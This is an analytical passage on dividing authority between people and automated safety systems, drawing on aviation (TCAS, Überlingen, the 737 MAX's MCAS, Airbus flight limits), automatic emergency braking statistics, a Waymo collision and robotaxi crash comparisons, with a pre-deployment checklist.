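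Correct human judgements can also go unnoticed. Podvig describes a technical fault in the mid-1970s that automatically ordered the command centres of the Soviet missile forces to go on alert. All but one of about thirty centres recognised the order as an error and did not follow it. In January 1978, the commander of a radar site was demonstrating the system to a party official and ran a simulated Chinese attack without telling his superiors. The alarm reached the General Staff, and the command centre of the early-warning army called it off about seven minutes before the missiles would have landed. Hardly anyone cites these incidents, though they are at least as good evidence for human judgement as Petrov's night, since they involved many people or an established chain of command.

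Judging whether people should be able to overrule a machine requires counting the times they overruled it wrongly as well as the times they were right. Suppose a machine raises 1,000 alarms, of which 990 are real and 10 are false. A person who correctly dismisses 8 of the false alarms, but also dismisses 5 per cent of the real ones, prevents 8 mistakes and makes about 50. The 8 correct dismissals are the ones people tend to retell. Whether allowing the person to overrule the machine is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. It is a bad choice if a missed danger does as much harm as a false activation, but a very good one if a false activation would start a war.

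### A checklist before deployment

The following checks will not find every misreading, but each would have exposed at least one of the problems above or made it easier to find.

1. Write down what the machine's rule takes for granted, and look for occasions when it won't be true. Airbus's checklist assumed a high altitude. Include assumptions about people, such as the assumption behind Autoland that nobody on board could fly.
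2. For each reading that can trigger the machine, list what else could produce it. The list should include odd lighting, dirt and steel plates, which can contribute to phantom braking, and also exercises and test data that someone has fed into the live system.
3. Ask experienced people what they would notice that the machine doesn't. Drivers, firefighters and school-bus drivers will think of different things. If the information exists as data, as with a map of power cuts, consider giving it to the machine.
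4. Trace every check back to its source. Two programs that use one sensor are not independent, and neither is a person who sees only the machine's conclusion. One false sensor reading can be enough to set off repeated wrong interventions, as on the Boeing 737 MAX.
5. Make the sensors disagree on purpose and see which one the software rejects. Repeat the test when the machine moves to a new place, where buses, road signs or uniforms may look different from those in its training data.
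6. Find out what the machine does when it is unsure, and whether that is safe wherever it might happen. Stopping is usually safe for one car in a quiet street, but not on a railway crossing or in front of a fire station.
7. Calculate what happens if every copy of the machine makes the same mistake at the same time, and if every copy asks for help at the same time.
8. Test the people who are supposed to catch its errors. They should not know when an error is coming, most of the machine's outputs should be correct, and they should have only as much time as they would in a real emergency. If they approve nearly everything, their approval does not count as a safeguard.
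9. Rehearse a large emergency with everyone who would be involved. The FAA requires airports to do this every three years. Koopman proposes a full rehearsal in San Francisco for robotaxis, because a simulation tests only the assumptions that someone thought to put into it.
10. Before the machine has any power to act, let it run in the background and record what it would have done, including the times when nothing happened. Review the occasions when it would have intervened and the person did not, and those when the person acted and it would not have. Some of these disagreements will be human errors, and the rest are the misreadings that the designers did not think of.

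## Deciding who has the last word

Rehearsals and tests reduce the machine's misreadings but never eliminate them, and the person it is meant to help will also misread some situations. Designers therefore have to decide in advance whose command takes effect when the two conflict, because there is no time to decide during an emergency.

### Four ways to divide authority

The simplest arrangement is to let the person override the machine at any moment with an ordinary action, such as pressing a button. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, argue for something close to this. People are responsible for what a system does even while it is in control, so they must be able to take full control of it. An easy override also protects against unforeseen misreadings. But a startled person can accidentally cancel the machine's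 help by flinching or grabbing the controls.

A stricter system accepts only a deliberate, forceful override. It might require the person to push much harder than usual, which rules out accidental touches. An autopilot with this feature would have disengaged before the Loganair aircraft dived. But people also push hard when they are frightened. A driver who has pressed the accelerator by mistake tends to press harder when the car surges, and a system that treats a hard press as an override would then stop intervening just when the driver needs it. The force of the press shows how much the driver wants the car to respond, but not whether they have understood the situation. Designers could instead require a sequence that panic is less likely to produce, such as releasing the accelerator and pressing it again, but this takes time and the driver would have to know about it.

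A third option is for the machine to have the final say within set limits, whatever the person does. This suits commands that are almost never sensible, such as pulling an airliner into a stall.

Authority can also shift to the automation as time runs out. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, gives Auto GCAS as an example. The system first warns the pilot. It does not intervene if the pilot pulls up hard, but takes control if the pilot does not respond. Relying on people to call for help works less well. Inagaki quotes the engineer William Rouse, who pointed out that anyone with enough spare attention to instruct a machine could probably manage without it. In one laboratory study that Inagaki cites, tired participants were less likely to switch on the automation even when they were supposed to.

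A shift of authority can surprise the person. To reduce this risk, Inagaki and two colleagues proposed in 1997 that in an emergency the machine should act at once while announcing what it is doing. In *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, Inagaki (2005) places this approach between giving the person a short time to veto the action and telling them only afterwards.

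The worst arrangement is one in which neither the human nor the automation clearly has the last word. At Nagoya in 1994, the pilot of an Airbus A300 accidentally switched the automation into the mode for abandoning a landing, then tried to land anyway. The autopilot treated his push on the controls as a disturbance and trimmed the nose up to counter it. He felt the aircraft resisting and pushed harder. The aircraft crashed even though the autopilot was following its instructions and the pilot was trying to land.

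### Helping a driver and blocking one

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, compare these options with simple probabilities. In one of their cases, a driver starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up from behind. The car can warn the driver, stiffen the steering wheel so that the driver has to push harder (soft protection), or ignore the driver's steering for a moment (hard protection). The probability of preventing the accident is

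P(car detects the lane change) × P(car recognises the danger) × P(driver gives way)

With hard protection, the last term is 1 because the driver has no choice. Hard protection therefore always prevents at least as many of these accidents as the other two.

The disadvantage of hard protection is that it blocks safe lane changes that the car wrongly classifies as dangerous. Suppose drivers begin 10,000 lane changes, of which 10 are dangerous. The car detects 95 per cent of all lane changes. Of those, it correctly identifies 95 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly classifies 2 per cent of the safe ones as dangerous. Hard protection then prevents about nine accidents and blocks about 190 safe lane changes. If 80 per cent of drivers give way when the wheel stiffens, soft protection prevents about seven accidents, and drivers can still complete the 190 safe lane changes by pushing against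 the wheel. Whether preventing two more accidents justifies blocking 190 safe lane changes depends on how often drivers change lanes to escape another danger.

Panic affects the last term of this calculation. A driver swerving in fright may not notice that the wheel has stiffened, or may push against it without thinking, so the 80 per cent could be much lower in an emergency than in a calm test.

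Braking for a driver who has not braked is an easier case, because the machine does not have to oppose the driver. In driving-simulator experiments in 2007 and 2008, Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai found that drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept having a lane change blocked, even though blocking prevented more accidents than warning. The simulated car never made a mistake, so false activations do not explain the drivers' reluctance. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but dislike one that stops them from doing what they want. Drivers may switch off a system they dislike where the law allows it, so a less forceful system that stays on could prevent more accidents than a more forceful one that gets switched off.

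### Abandoning a take-off

Inagaki's best-known analysis concerns an engine failure while an airliner is accelerating along the runway, when the pilot has to either stop or continue. The standard rule depends on a speed called V1, which the crew works out before each take-off from the aircraft's weight, the runway and other conditions. If the engine fails below V1, the pilot should stop. From V1 onwards, the pilot should take off on the remaining engine or engines and come back to land.

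The rule is simple, but the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what it means, decide and pull back the throttles. A burst tyre or a bird strike can feel much like an engine failure.

A rough calculation shows that hesitating is more dangerous at higher speed. Suppose V1 is 140 knots, the aircraft gains about 4 knots a second and brakes at 3 metres per second squared, and the runway is only just long enough for a stop from V1. If the pilot hesitates for two seconds at 80 knots before braking, the aircraft needs about 140 metres more to stop, and more than a kilometre of runway is still left. If the pilot hesitates for two seconds at 140 knots, the aircraft needs about 250 metres more and runs off the end at about 75 knots.

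Inagaki's model compares the expected loss when the pilot has authority with the expected loss when the computer has it, given that an engine-failure alert has appeared. It allows for three things that a simple comparison of reaction times would leave out:

- The sensor can give a false alert.
- The pilot may judge the alert correctly, misjudge it, or be unable to decide and hesitate.
- A wrong or late decision costs more in some situations than in others.

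Suppose, for illustration, that one alert in ten is false and the computer stops the aircraft at every alert, while the pilot recognises every false alert but hesitates over 20 per cent of the real ones. At low speed, suppose a needless stop is a loss of 1 unit and a late stop a loss of 0.1. The expected loss per alert is then 0.1 if the computer decides and about 0.02 if the pilot does. Close to V1, suppose a needless stop is a loss of 5 units, because hard braking from high speed is risky, and a late stop a loss of 100. The expected loss per alert is then 0.5 if the computer decides and 18 if the pilot does.

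Inagaki found the same pattern in general form. The pilot should have authority far below V1, and the computer should have it very close to V1 if the pilot might be unable to decide whether the engine has failed. At speeds in between, who should have authority depends on the circumstances. Inagaki concluded that the decision should be neither fully automated nor always left to the pilot.

This proof is about a model, and its conclusion depends on the probabilities and losses assumed. If false alerts were common, or pilots rarely hesitated, the range of speeds in which the computer should decide would shrink or disappear. The result also assumes that the computer applies the rule correctly once it has authority. Still, the analysis shows what a designer has to measure and why always giving the human the last word can lead to deaths at certain moments.

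Inagaki also examined whether a better display could let the pilot keep authority. An "Engine failure" alert means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it. Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, found in an experiment that a display reading "Go" or "Abort" worked better. Decisions were still less accurate than when authority could pass to the machine, but changing the display is a much smaller change, and a pilot who may be startled no longer has to interpret the alert.

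On some airliners, automation already has a little authority over the decision to stop a takeoff. It delays the fire bell until the aircraft has climbed to about 400 feet or about 25 seconds have passed since V1, so that the bell cannot startle the crew into stopping too late. The pilots still decide whether to stop, but the designers control which warnings they hear as they decide.

### TCAS and the collision at Überlingen

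The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and uses fixed rules to calculate whether one of them is a threat. If so, it issues a spoken instruction to climb or descend, called a resolution advisory. When both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The advisory comes 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest, and pilots should respond within five seconds. The standard system does not move the controls itself.

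On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev Tu-154 were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich noticed late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. According to the cockpit timeline in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, one member of the Tupolev's crew pointed out that the system was telling them to climb, and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. The Tupolev kept descending, as did the Boeing, whose pilots were following TCAS. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

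FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the BFU named two immediate causes: air traffic control noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller's instructions even after TCAS issued a command to climb. The investigators also found the procedures for using TCAS ambiguous.

The controller's instruction would have been safe if the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, because the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. The aircraft would also have separated if both crews had followed TCAS. They collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller, who did not know what instructions TCAS had given either crew. When several people and machines act at once, choosing which one has the last word matters less than making sure everyone follows the same one.

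TCAS should take priority over the controller because it coordinates both aircraft within seconds. After the collision, the International Civil Aviation Organization made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

People do not always follow a clear rule. The Swiss Accident Investigation Board's *Final Report no. 2165* deals with a near-collision in June 2011 between a Germanwings Airbus and a small business jet. According to a summary that Squawk7777 (2013) posted on a pilots' forum, the two aircraft came within 50 feet of each other vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally. One crew followed TCAS at first, then obeyed air traffic control instead.

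In 2007, Kuchar and Drumm of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory used radar recordings from the Boston area to report how pilots responded to TCAS instructions to climb. Only 13 per cent responded as quickly and strongly as TCAS assumes. Another 63 per cent moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and 24 per cent moved the opposite way. Some of those pilots had probably seen the other aircraft and judged that there was no danger, so the figures do not measure panic. They are also old and come from one area. But they show that even trained crews given a simple spoken instruction often do not respond as promptly as a safety system needs them to.

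Starting with the A380 in 2009, Airbus let the autopilot fly the advisory while the pilots watch, ready to disconnect it if they have reason to. This removes the slow and weak responses and protects a crew that is startled into doing nothing. The autopilot will also fly a wrong advisory, for example if the other aircraft reports a false altitude. That risk seems worth taking, since pilots are supposed to obey the same advisory and can seldom check it in five seconds.

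### Hard limits and soft ones

Airbus and Boeing both use fixed rules to keep their fly-by-wire airliners within safe limits, but they differ on whether a pilot can exceed those limits. In these aircraft, computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. Airbus's limits are normally hard, meaning the pilot cannot override them. If the pilot of an A320 pulls the stick fully back, the computers raise the nose as far as they can without stalling the aircraft or exceeding 2.5 g. They also prevent the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees. The limits on Boeing's 777 are soft. Beyond 35 degrees of bank, for instance, the control wheel becomes heavy and pushes back, but a pilot who applies enough force can bank further.

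Hard limits are most useful when a frightened pilot has to avoid a mountain. The pilot can pull the stick all the way back, and the computers make the aircraft climb as steeply as it can without stalling. Inagaki describes a 1995 accident near Cali, Colombia, involving a Boeing 757, an older design without such protection. Its pilots had to remember everything themselves. They pulled up immediately when the ground warning sounded, but they had left the speed brakes out from the descent, and the aircraft hit a mountain. Hardly anyone would want full power and speed brakes at the same time, so Inagaki suggests that the aircraft could retract the brakes automatically. This would be easier to justify than overruling the pilot, because it would carry out what the pilot is evidently trying to do.

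Supporters of soft limits reply that a pilot may need to go beyond what the designers allowed. In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell out of control over the Pacific. It was subjected to more than 5 g during the dive and recovery, twice the normal limit on an Airbus, and landed with a damaged tail. A hard limit might have made that recovery impossible, although hard protections might also have prevented the fall.

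Hard limits do most harm when the data behind them are false. In 2008, a faulty unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 sent brief false readings of the angle at which the wing met the air. The readings made the aircraft appear close to a stall, so the flight computers twice pushed the nose down in level flight. The captain pulled back, and at first the aircraft did not respond. More than 100 people were injured, some seriously, though the crew landed safely. Airbus designs its aircraft to drop some protections when sensors disagree, but this creates another danger. On Air France 447, the stall protection disappeared just as the crew became confused.

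Accident rates do not settle the argument, because the two companies' aircraft differ in many other ways. The choice depends on which error is more likely in a given situation. A hard limit makes sense where the sensors are reliable and independent, and where a sensible pilot would almost never cross it. If either condition is doubtful, a soft limit is the better default, even though some frightened pilots will push through it.

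### The Boeing 737 MAX

On the 737 MAX, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could act on badly wrong sensor data, and the backup depended on startled pilots. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS turned the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

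On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, that sensor gave false readings shortly after take-off. MCAS pushed the nose down, and when the pilots trimmed it up again, MCAS pushed it down again a few seconds later. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

Jalaeian and colleagues use the two crashes as an example of automation that does not defer to people. That is partly right. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the tail from trimming the nose down. Boeing had disabled this for MCAS, which was meant to work while a pilot was pulling back, so the override a frightened pilot would naturally try first had no effect on it. But the pilots could still cut the power to the trim motor with two switches, provided they recognised what was wrong. On the day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same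 aircraft and used the switches. A third pilot was in the cockpit that day, with no controls to handle. The Ethiopian crew also used the switches, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail back by hand.

Boeing's safety case relied on pilots to make this correction within seconds. According to a 2020 report by the transport committee of the US House of Representatives, federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. In one of Boeing's simulator tests in 2012, a test pilot took more than ten seconds.

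The American accident investigator, the NTSB, reported in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that the crews' responses had not matched what Boeing assumed when it assessed the danger of an MCAS failure. Boeing had tested unwanted MCAS commands in isolation, but on the accident flights the faulty sensor also set off speed and altitude alerts and a stall warning that shook the control column. The NTSB also found that FAA guidance allowed such assumptions without giving clear direction on how several alerts at once might affect a crew.

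The seven recommendations to the FAA concern this gap. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reports that the NTSB wanted Boeing to account for all the alerts a crew might face, and to change the displays, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as expected. It also wanted similar checks on most other airliners, and better methods of testing assumptions about pilots before certification. AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms* notes that the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions.

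It also doesn't establish how much of the crews' difficulty was due to stress, because confusing alerts would slow down a calm pilot too. Clint Balog, an expert on human performance in aviation, told the Daily Herald that cascading alerts add to pilots' load in an emergency, but that some pilots stay focused through almost any number of them. People writing a safety case cannot assume that one of those pilots will be on board.

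Stress therefore weakens the case for leaving the task to a person, but it equally weakens the case for relying on a person to back up the machine. Engineers often estimate how frequently both will fail by multiplying the chance that the machine fails by the chance that the person then fails to correct it. Suppose the machine fails once in 10,000 flights and pilots correct 99 per cent of its failures. One flight in a million is then lost. But if the fault that causes the machine to fail also sets off many false alarms in the cockpit, pilots may correct only half of its failures. The loss rate then rises to one flight in 20,000, fifty times as high. The multiplication is valid only if the second probability is based on how people perform when they face the machine's failure with all its side effects.

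Long experience with a reliable machine makes the human backup even weaker. In an experiment that Inagaki describes, 20 students used a simulated cruise control that could brake only gently and alerted them whenever they had to brake hard themselves. After seven trials with correct alerts, the alert failed to sound, and the students braked significantly later than before. They were under no great stress, but they had learned to wait for the alert.

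Boeing changed MCAS to rely less on the pilots. The system now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once for each high reading, and its command is limited so that pilots can always counter it by pulling on the column. These changes give pilots back a natural override and make them less likely to need it.

### Oversight when there is no time

European law will require human oversight of many systems that use learned models. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and use a stop button or similar procedure to halt it in a safe state. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context.

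Article 14 would not have applied directly to most of the systems in this section. The act generally excludes systems that follow only rules written by people, such as TCAS and MCAS. It leaves cars and aircraft mainly to their own safety laws, which must take its requirements into account. The act would cover a learned safety component that helped run an electricity grid, where Sharma and Pursiainen think some decisions must be made within milliseconds, which is too little time for anyone to press a button.

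A stop button is also not always safe. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a survey of robot safety published in July 2026, points out that stopping can be dangerous when a robot is balancing, carrying a load or touching something. The safest response may be to put the load down first. According to the survey, human intervention also offers little protection if the operator lacks the information, time or authority to use it.

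Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, looks for options between leaving a system alone and shutting it down. In his account, an intervention changes what the system does for a limited time, and then the system resumes. In his example, the driver of a self-parking car might pause it while small children go past, steer briefly by hand to avoid tree roots, or tell the car to stay farther from the tree this time. The car then continues parking. Because the change ends by itself, the driver cannot forget to switch the automation back on.

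The pilots of the King Air that landed itself near Denver could have used such an interface to change radio frequency while Autoland kept flying. But they had minutes to act, and the parking driver Herrmann describes has time too. Herrmann's proposals help little in the last two seconds before a collision.

Inagaki cites a computer simulation of a nuclear emergency procedure in which the work finished soonest, on average, when the machine went ahead unless the operator objected within a set time. Operators had the least mental work when the machine acted first and told them afterwards. A short veto period is also a safeguard only when there is time to use it, as with a valve that can wait half a minute but not a car that has to brake at once.

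Where a person cannot intervene in time, oversight has to happen before and after the event. Beforehand, people can decide where the machine may act, how strongly, on what evidence, and which of the driver's actions will cancel it. They can also prohibit its use where those conditions are not met. Afterwards, if they have records and the power to act on what they find, they can review its interventions, including the harmless ones, and change the rules or withdraw the system. Giving an operator a stop button they cannot press in time provides neither form of oversight and mainly determines who gets blamed.

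## Measuring whether the intervention helps

Reviewing a machine's interventions is useful only if people can tell whether the interventions helped. When a car brakes automatically and no crash follows, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

Researchers have to compare the same kind of emergency with and without the system. They also have to subtract the harm that false activations cause from the harm that the system prevents, including harm to people outside the car. Most studies do the comparison fairly well but hardly attempt the subtraction.

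### Comparing crash rates

Comparing the crash rates of cars with and without automatic emergency braking (AEB) can be misleading, because cars with AEB tend to be newer and their owners may drive more carefully or cover different distances. Researchers seldom know how far each car has travelled.

Quasi-induced exposure can estimate a system's effect without mileage data. Researchers compare the number of crashes the system should prevent with the number it should not affect, using the second number as a proxy for how much the cars were on the road. Suppose cars without automatic emergency braking (AEB) hit the vehicle ahead 1,000 times and are hit from behind 1,000 times. If cars with AEB hit the vehicle ahead 500 times and are also hit from behind 1,000 times, AEB seems to prevent half of the crashes into the vehicle ahead.

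This method can hide the harm from false activations and even make the system look better. Suppose needless braking causes another 100 drivers to run into the back of cars with AEB. The ratio falls from 500 in 1,000 to 500 in 1,100, and the estimated benefit rises from 50 to 55 per cent. Researchers can avoid this by comparing against a different type of crash, but being hit from behind is a common choice.

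The largest recent studies come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers share data with NHTSA, and the non-profit MITRE Corporation analyses the data. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with 21.2 million police-reported crashes in 16 American states. The combined data included 7.7 million vehicles in crashes, 2.1 million of them in the kinds of crash that the systems studied might prevent.

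Cars with automatic emergency braking (AEB) ran into the back of another vehicle 49 per cent less often than cars without it. The reduction was 46 per cent for model years 2015 to 2017 and 52 per cent for 2021 to 2023. Among vehicles with AEB, each additional 1,000 pounds (about 450 kg) of weight was associated with roughly 4 per cent more of these crashes.

PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), a second analysis of the same data, found a larger reduction, 55.3 per cent, in crashes with moderate or worse injuries. The "up to 60%" reduction in rear-end injury crashes given in MITRE's web summary, *Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury* (PARTS), is the top of a range, not the average.

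With this much data, chance is unlikely to explain a reduction of about half, but other uncertainties remain. PARTS has data on which cars left the factory with AEB, but not on whether it was on at the time of the crash. If one driver in ten had switched it off, a 49 per cent reduction across all cars fitted with AEB would mean about 54 per cent for those with it on. A crash that AEB makes so mild that nobody calls the police also counts as prevented.

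Every car with AEB in the data also had a forward collision warning. The 49 per cent therefore measures the combined effect of the warning and the automatic braking, and does not show how often the system had to brake for the driver.

### Pedestrians and darkness

When NHTSA issued its AEB standard in 2024, it cited older estimates of 50 per cent fewer front-to-rear crashes and 25 to 27 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes. The PARTS results agree with the first estimate but not the second. Its November 2025 analysis found that pedestrian AEB reduced frontal crashes with people outside vehicles by 8.5 per cent. The estimated reduction for fatal or serious injuries was 10 per cent, but this was too uncertain to establish whether the system helps more in severe crashes.

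Earlier studies differ widely. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, listed several in a petition to regulators. IIHS (2022) reported 35 per cent fewer pedestrian-related insurance claims, while two other studies of General Motors and Toyota cars found reductions of 14 and 16 per cent that could have been due to chance. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* describes another study, in which Jessica Cicchino examined nearly 1,500 police-reported crashes. Digital Insurance's *Pedestrian crash avoidance tech works but not in the dark, IIHS* reports that she found a 27 per cent lower crash rate overall.

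Part of the gap between 27 and 8.5 per cent may come from what each study counted. PARTS included cyclists and people on scooters or in wheelchairs, whom an early system might not have recognised. Cicchino compared vehicles of the same model with and without the optional system, and the buyers who chose it may have been more cautious. Promising a reduction of a quarter on the older evidence would be unwise.

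The average also hides a serious weakness on unlit roads at night. Streetsblog USA's *STUDY* (2022) quotes Cicchino's finding that the system made "no difference in the odds" of a pedestrian crash in those conditions, which account for more than a third of pedestrian deaths. If they accounted for 20 per cent of pedestrian crashes and 35 per cent of deaths, and the system prevented a third of crashes and deaths in all other conditions, it would prevent 27 per cent of crashes overall but only 22 per cent of deaths.

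Newer pedestrian automatic emergency braking systems are better but still have trouble in the dark, according to tests by the motoring organisation AAA. Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025) reports that high-visibility clothing sometimes made a pedestrian less likely to be detected.

### Insurance claims

Insurers learn of many crashes that nobody reports to the police. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports that the Highway Loss Data Institute, an affiliate of IIHS, found 13 per cent fewer property damage claims for cars with AEB.

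This is consistent with the 49 per cent from PARTS, because the claims include scrapes in car parks and other collisions that AEB is not meant to prevent. If about a quarter of claims came from running into the vehicle ahead, halving those crashes would reduce all claims by about 13 per cent. But claims often lack the detail needed to check that share. Counting claims against the owners of cars with AEB can also miss crashes caused by false activations, because when a car brakes for nothing and is hit from behind, the rear driver's insurer usually pays.

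Needless braking can hurt people without causing a crash. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* describes workplace injury reports that the news site TechCrunch examined. Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, mostly from hard braking. One driver could not work for more than 150 days after an unexplained braking event. A crash database or a count of vehicle damage claims might miss that injury. The reports concern robotaxis under test, so they don't give a rate for ordinary AEB, but they show why a complete evaluation also needs a log of every activation and how it affected the people inside and behind the car.

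### Reconstructing the collision in Santa Monica

Investigators can also reconstruct a single emergency and calculate what a person would have done. Waymo did this after one of its cars, with nobody aboard, hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, on the morning of 23 January 2026.

According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the girl got out of the last of five cars queuing at a junction. She crossed the road quickly between that car and the large SUV in front. The Waymo was coming the other way at 17 mph (27 km/h). It braked, hit her with its front right corner and stopped almost immediately. She reported minor injuries.

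Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) claims that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB's preliminary report confirms the 17 mph figure but gives no impact speed, so the 6 mph and 14 mph figures are Waymo's own.

The 14 mph figure comes from NIEON, Waymo's model of an ideal driver who is not impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. The modelled driver starts to respond when the scene differs clearly enough from what a driver would expect. The model sets a higher standard than the average driver, who is sometimes tired or looking at a phone, and no real person meets it all the time.

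Waymo's post does not give the reaction time or braking force behind the 14 mph figure, which depends heavily on both. By a rough calculation, if car and driver both braked at 0.9 g, the car began braking about 2.9 metres before it reached the girl, and the modelled driver would have begun about 1.1 metres before. At 17 mph, the car covers the difference in only 0.24 seconds. The modelled impact speed would fall to about 11 mph if the driver reacted a tenth of a second sooner and rise to about 16 mph if the driver reacted a tenth of a second later.

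The modelled driver's reactions do not seem slow. If the software needed 0.3 seconds to respond, the modelled driver needed about 0.54, less than the drivers in Lechner and Malaterre's experiment. The comparison is weaker on approach speed, because Waymo puts the human driver in the "same situation". Those reaction times imply that the girl came into view about 5.1 metres ahead. At 12 mph, the same driver would have stopped before reaching her.

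A careful person might have been driving that slowly. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) notes that it was drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The agency opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", including whether it kept to the speed limits. The collision happened in a 25 mph zone, only about 12 metres past the end of a 15 mph zone.

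NHTSA also asked Waymo for video of the 30 seconds before contact, an explanation of the software's decisions and details of any simulations, according to the questions included in Waymo's reply. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. Even if investigators confirm that the car braked sooner than any person could, they may conclude that it should have approached more slowly.

### Comparing robotaxis with human drivers

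One collision cannot establish whether robotaxis are safer overall, and raw crash counts can mislead. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) found that Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025. But Waymo also put more cars on the road, and it has to report many bumps that human drivers don't have to. In 82 of this year's 186 reported crashes, the Waymo was standing still.

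In *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS preprint, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) tried to make the comparison fair. They read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes on public roads from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22 per cent met that standard or might have. Waymo's driverless cars, which had covered about 50 million miles, were involved in 64 of these crashes. They compared those 64 with police-reported crashes in the same areas and years, leaving out motorways.

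In the table, a ratio of 1 means Waymo's cars and human drivers had the same crash rate per mile. The rows on rear-end crashes cover only those involving two vehicles.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Running into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
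| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |
| Causing non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |

Overall, Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower. It was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. Weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove still gives a reduction of about 67 per cent, so the mix of cities does not explain the result.

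The row for being hit from behind is a rough check on false activations. If Waymo's cars often braked unnecessarily, other drivers should hit them from behind more often than they hit one another. They seem to hit Waymo's cars less often, although the interval just includes no difference.

The results for pedestrians and cyclists are much too uncertain to support a claim either way. The lack of fatal crashes is no more informative. In the human data, drivers were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, so a fleet that was no safer would have had about one such crash over 50 million miles and could easily have had none.

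Some of the difference may come from where and how the cars were used. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Almost half of the crashed Waymo cars were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Judging from a short description whether someone would have called the police is also subjective, though Teoh and colleagues counted the doubtful cases against Waymo. They warn that the results may not apply to other companies or new cities.

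Waymo also estimates 79 per cent fewer injury crashes over 56.7 million miles and says the IIHS study validates this estimate, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). The two analyses are not independent, because they cover many of the same miles and both depend on mileage that Waymo supplied. More recently, after 170 million miles, Waymo has claimed 92 per cent fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, notes that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete.

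IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo because other companies do not publish comparable mileage. IIHS president David Harkey says in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the current data collection system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

Robotaxi crash rates also do not measure the benefit of emergency intervention, because a robotaxi may avoid a crash by leaving a longer gap or slowing down a minute earlier.

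### Is the machine correcting stress?

None of these crash studies measured whether the drivers were stressed. Harkey says Waymo's cars do better because human drivers "can be impaired or drowsy or suffer lapses in attention", and Teoh and colleagues add that some drive aggressively. A machine that prevented only crashes with these causes could still have a much lower crash rate than human drivers.

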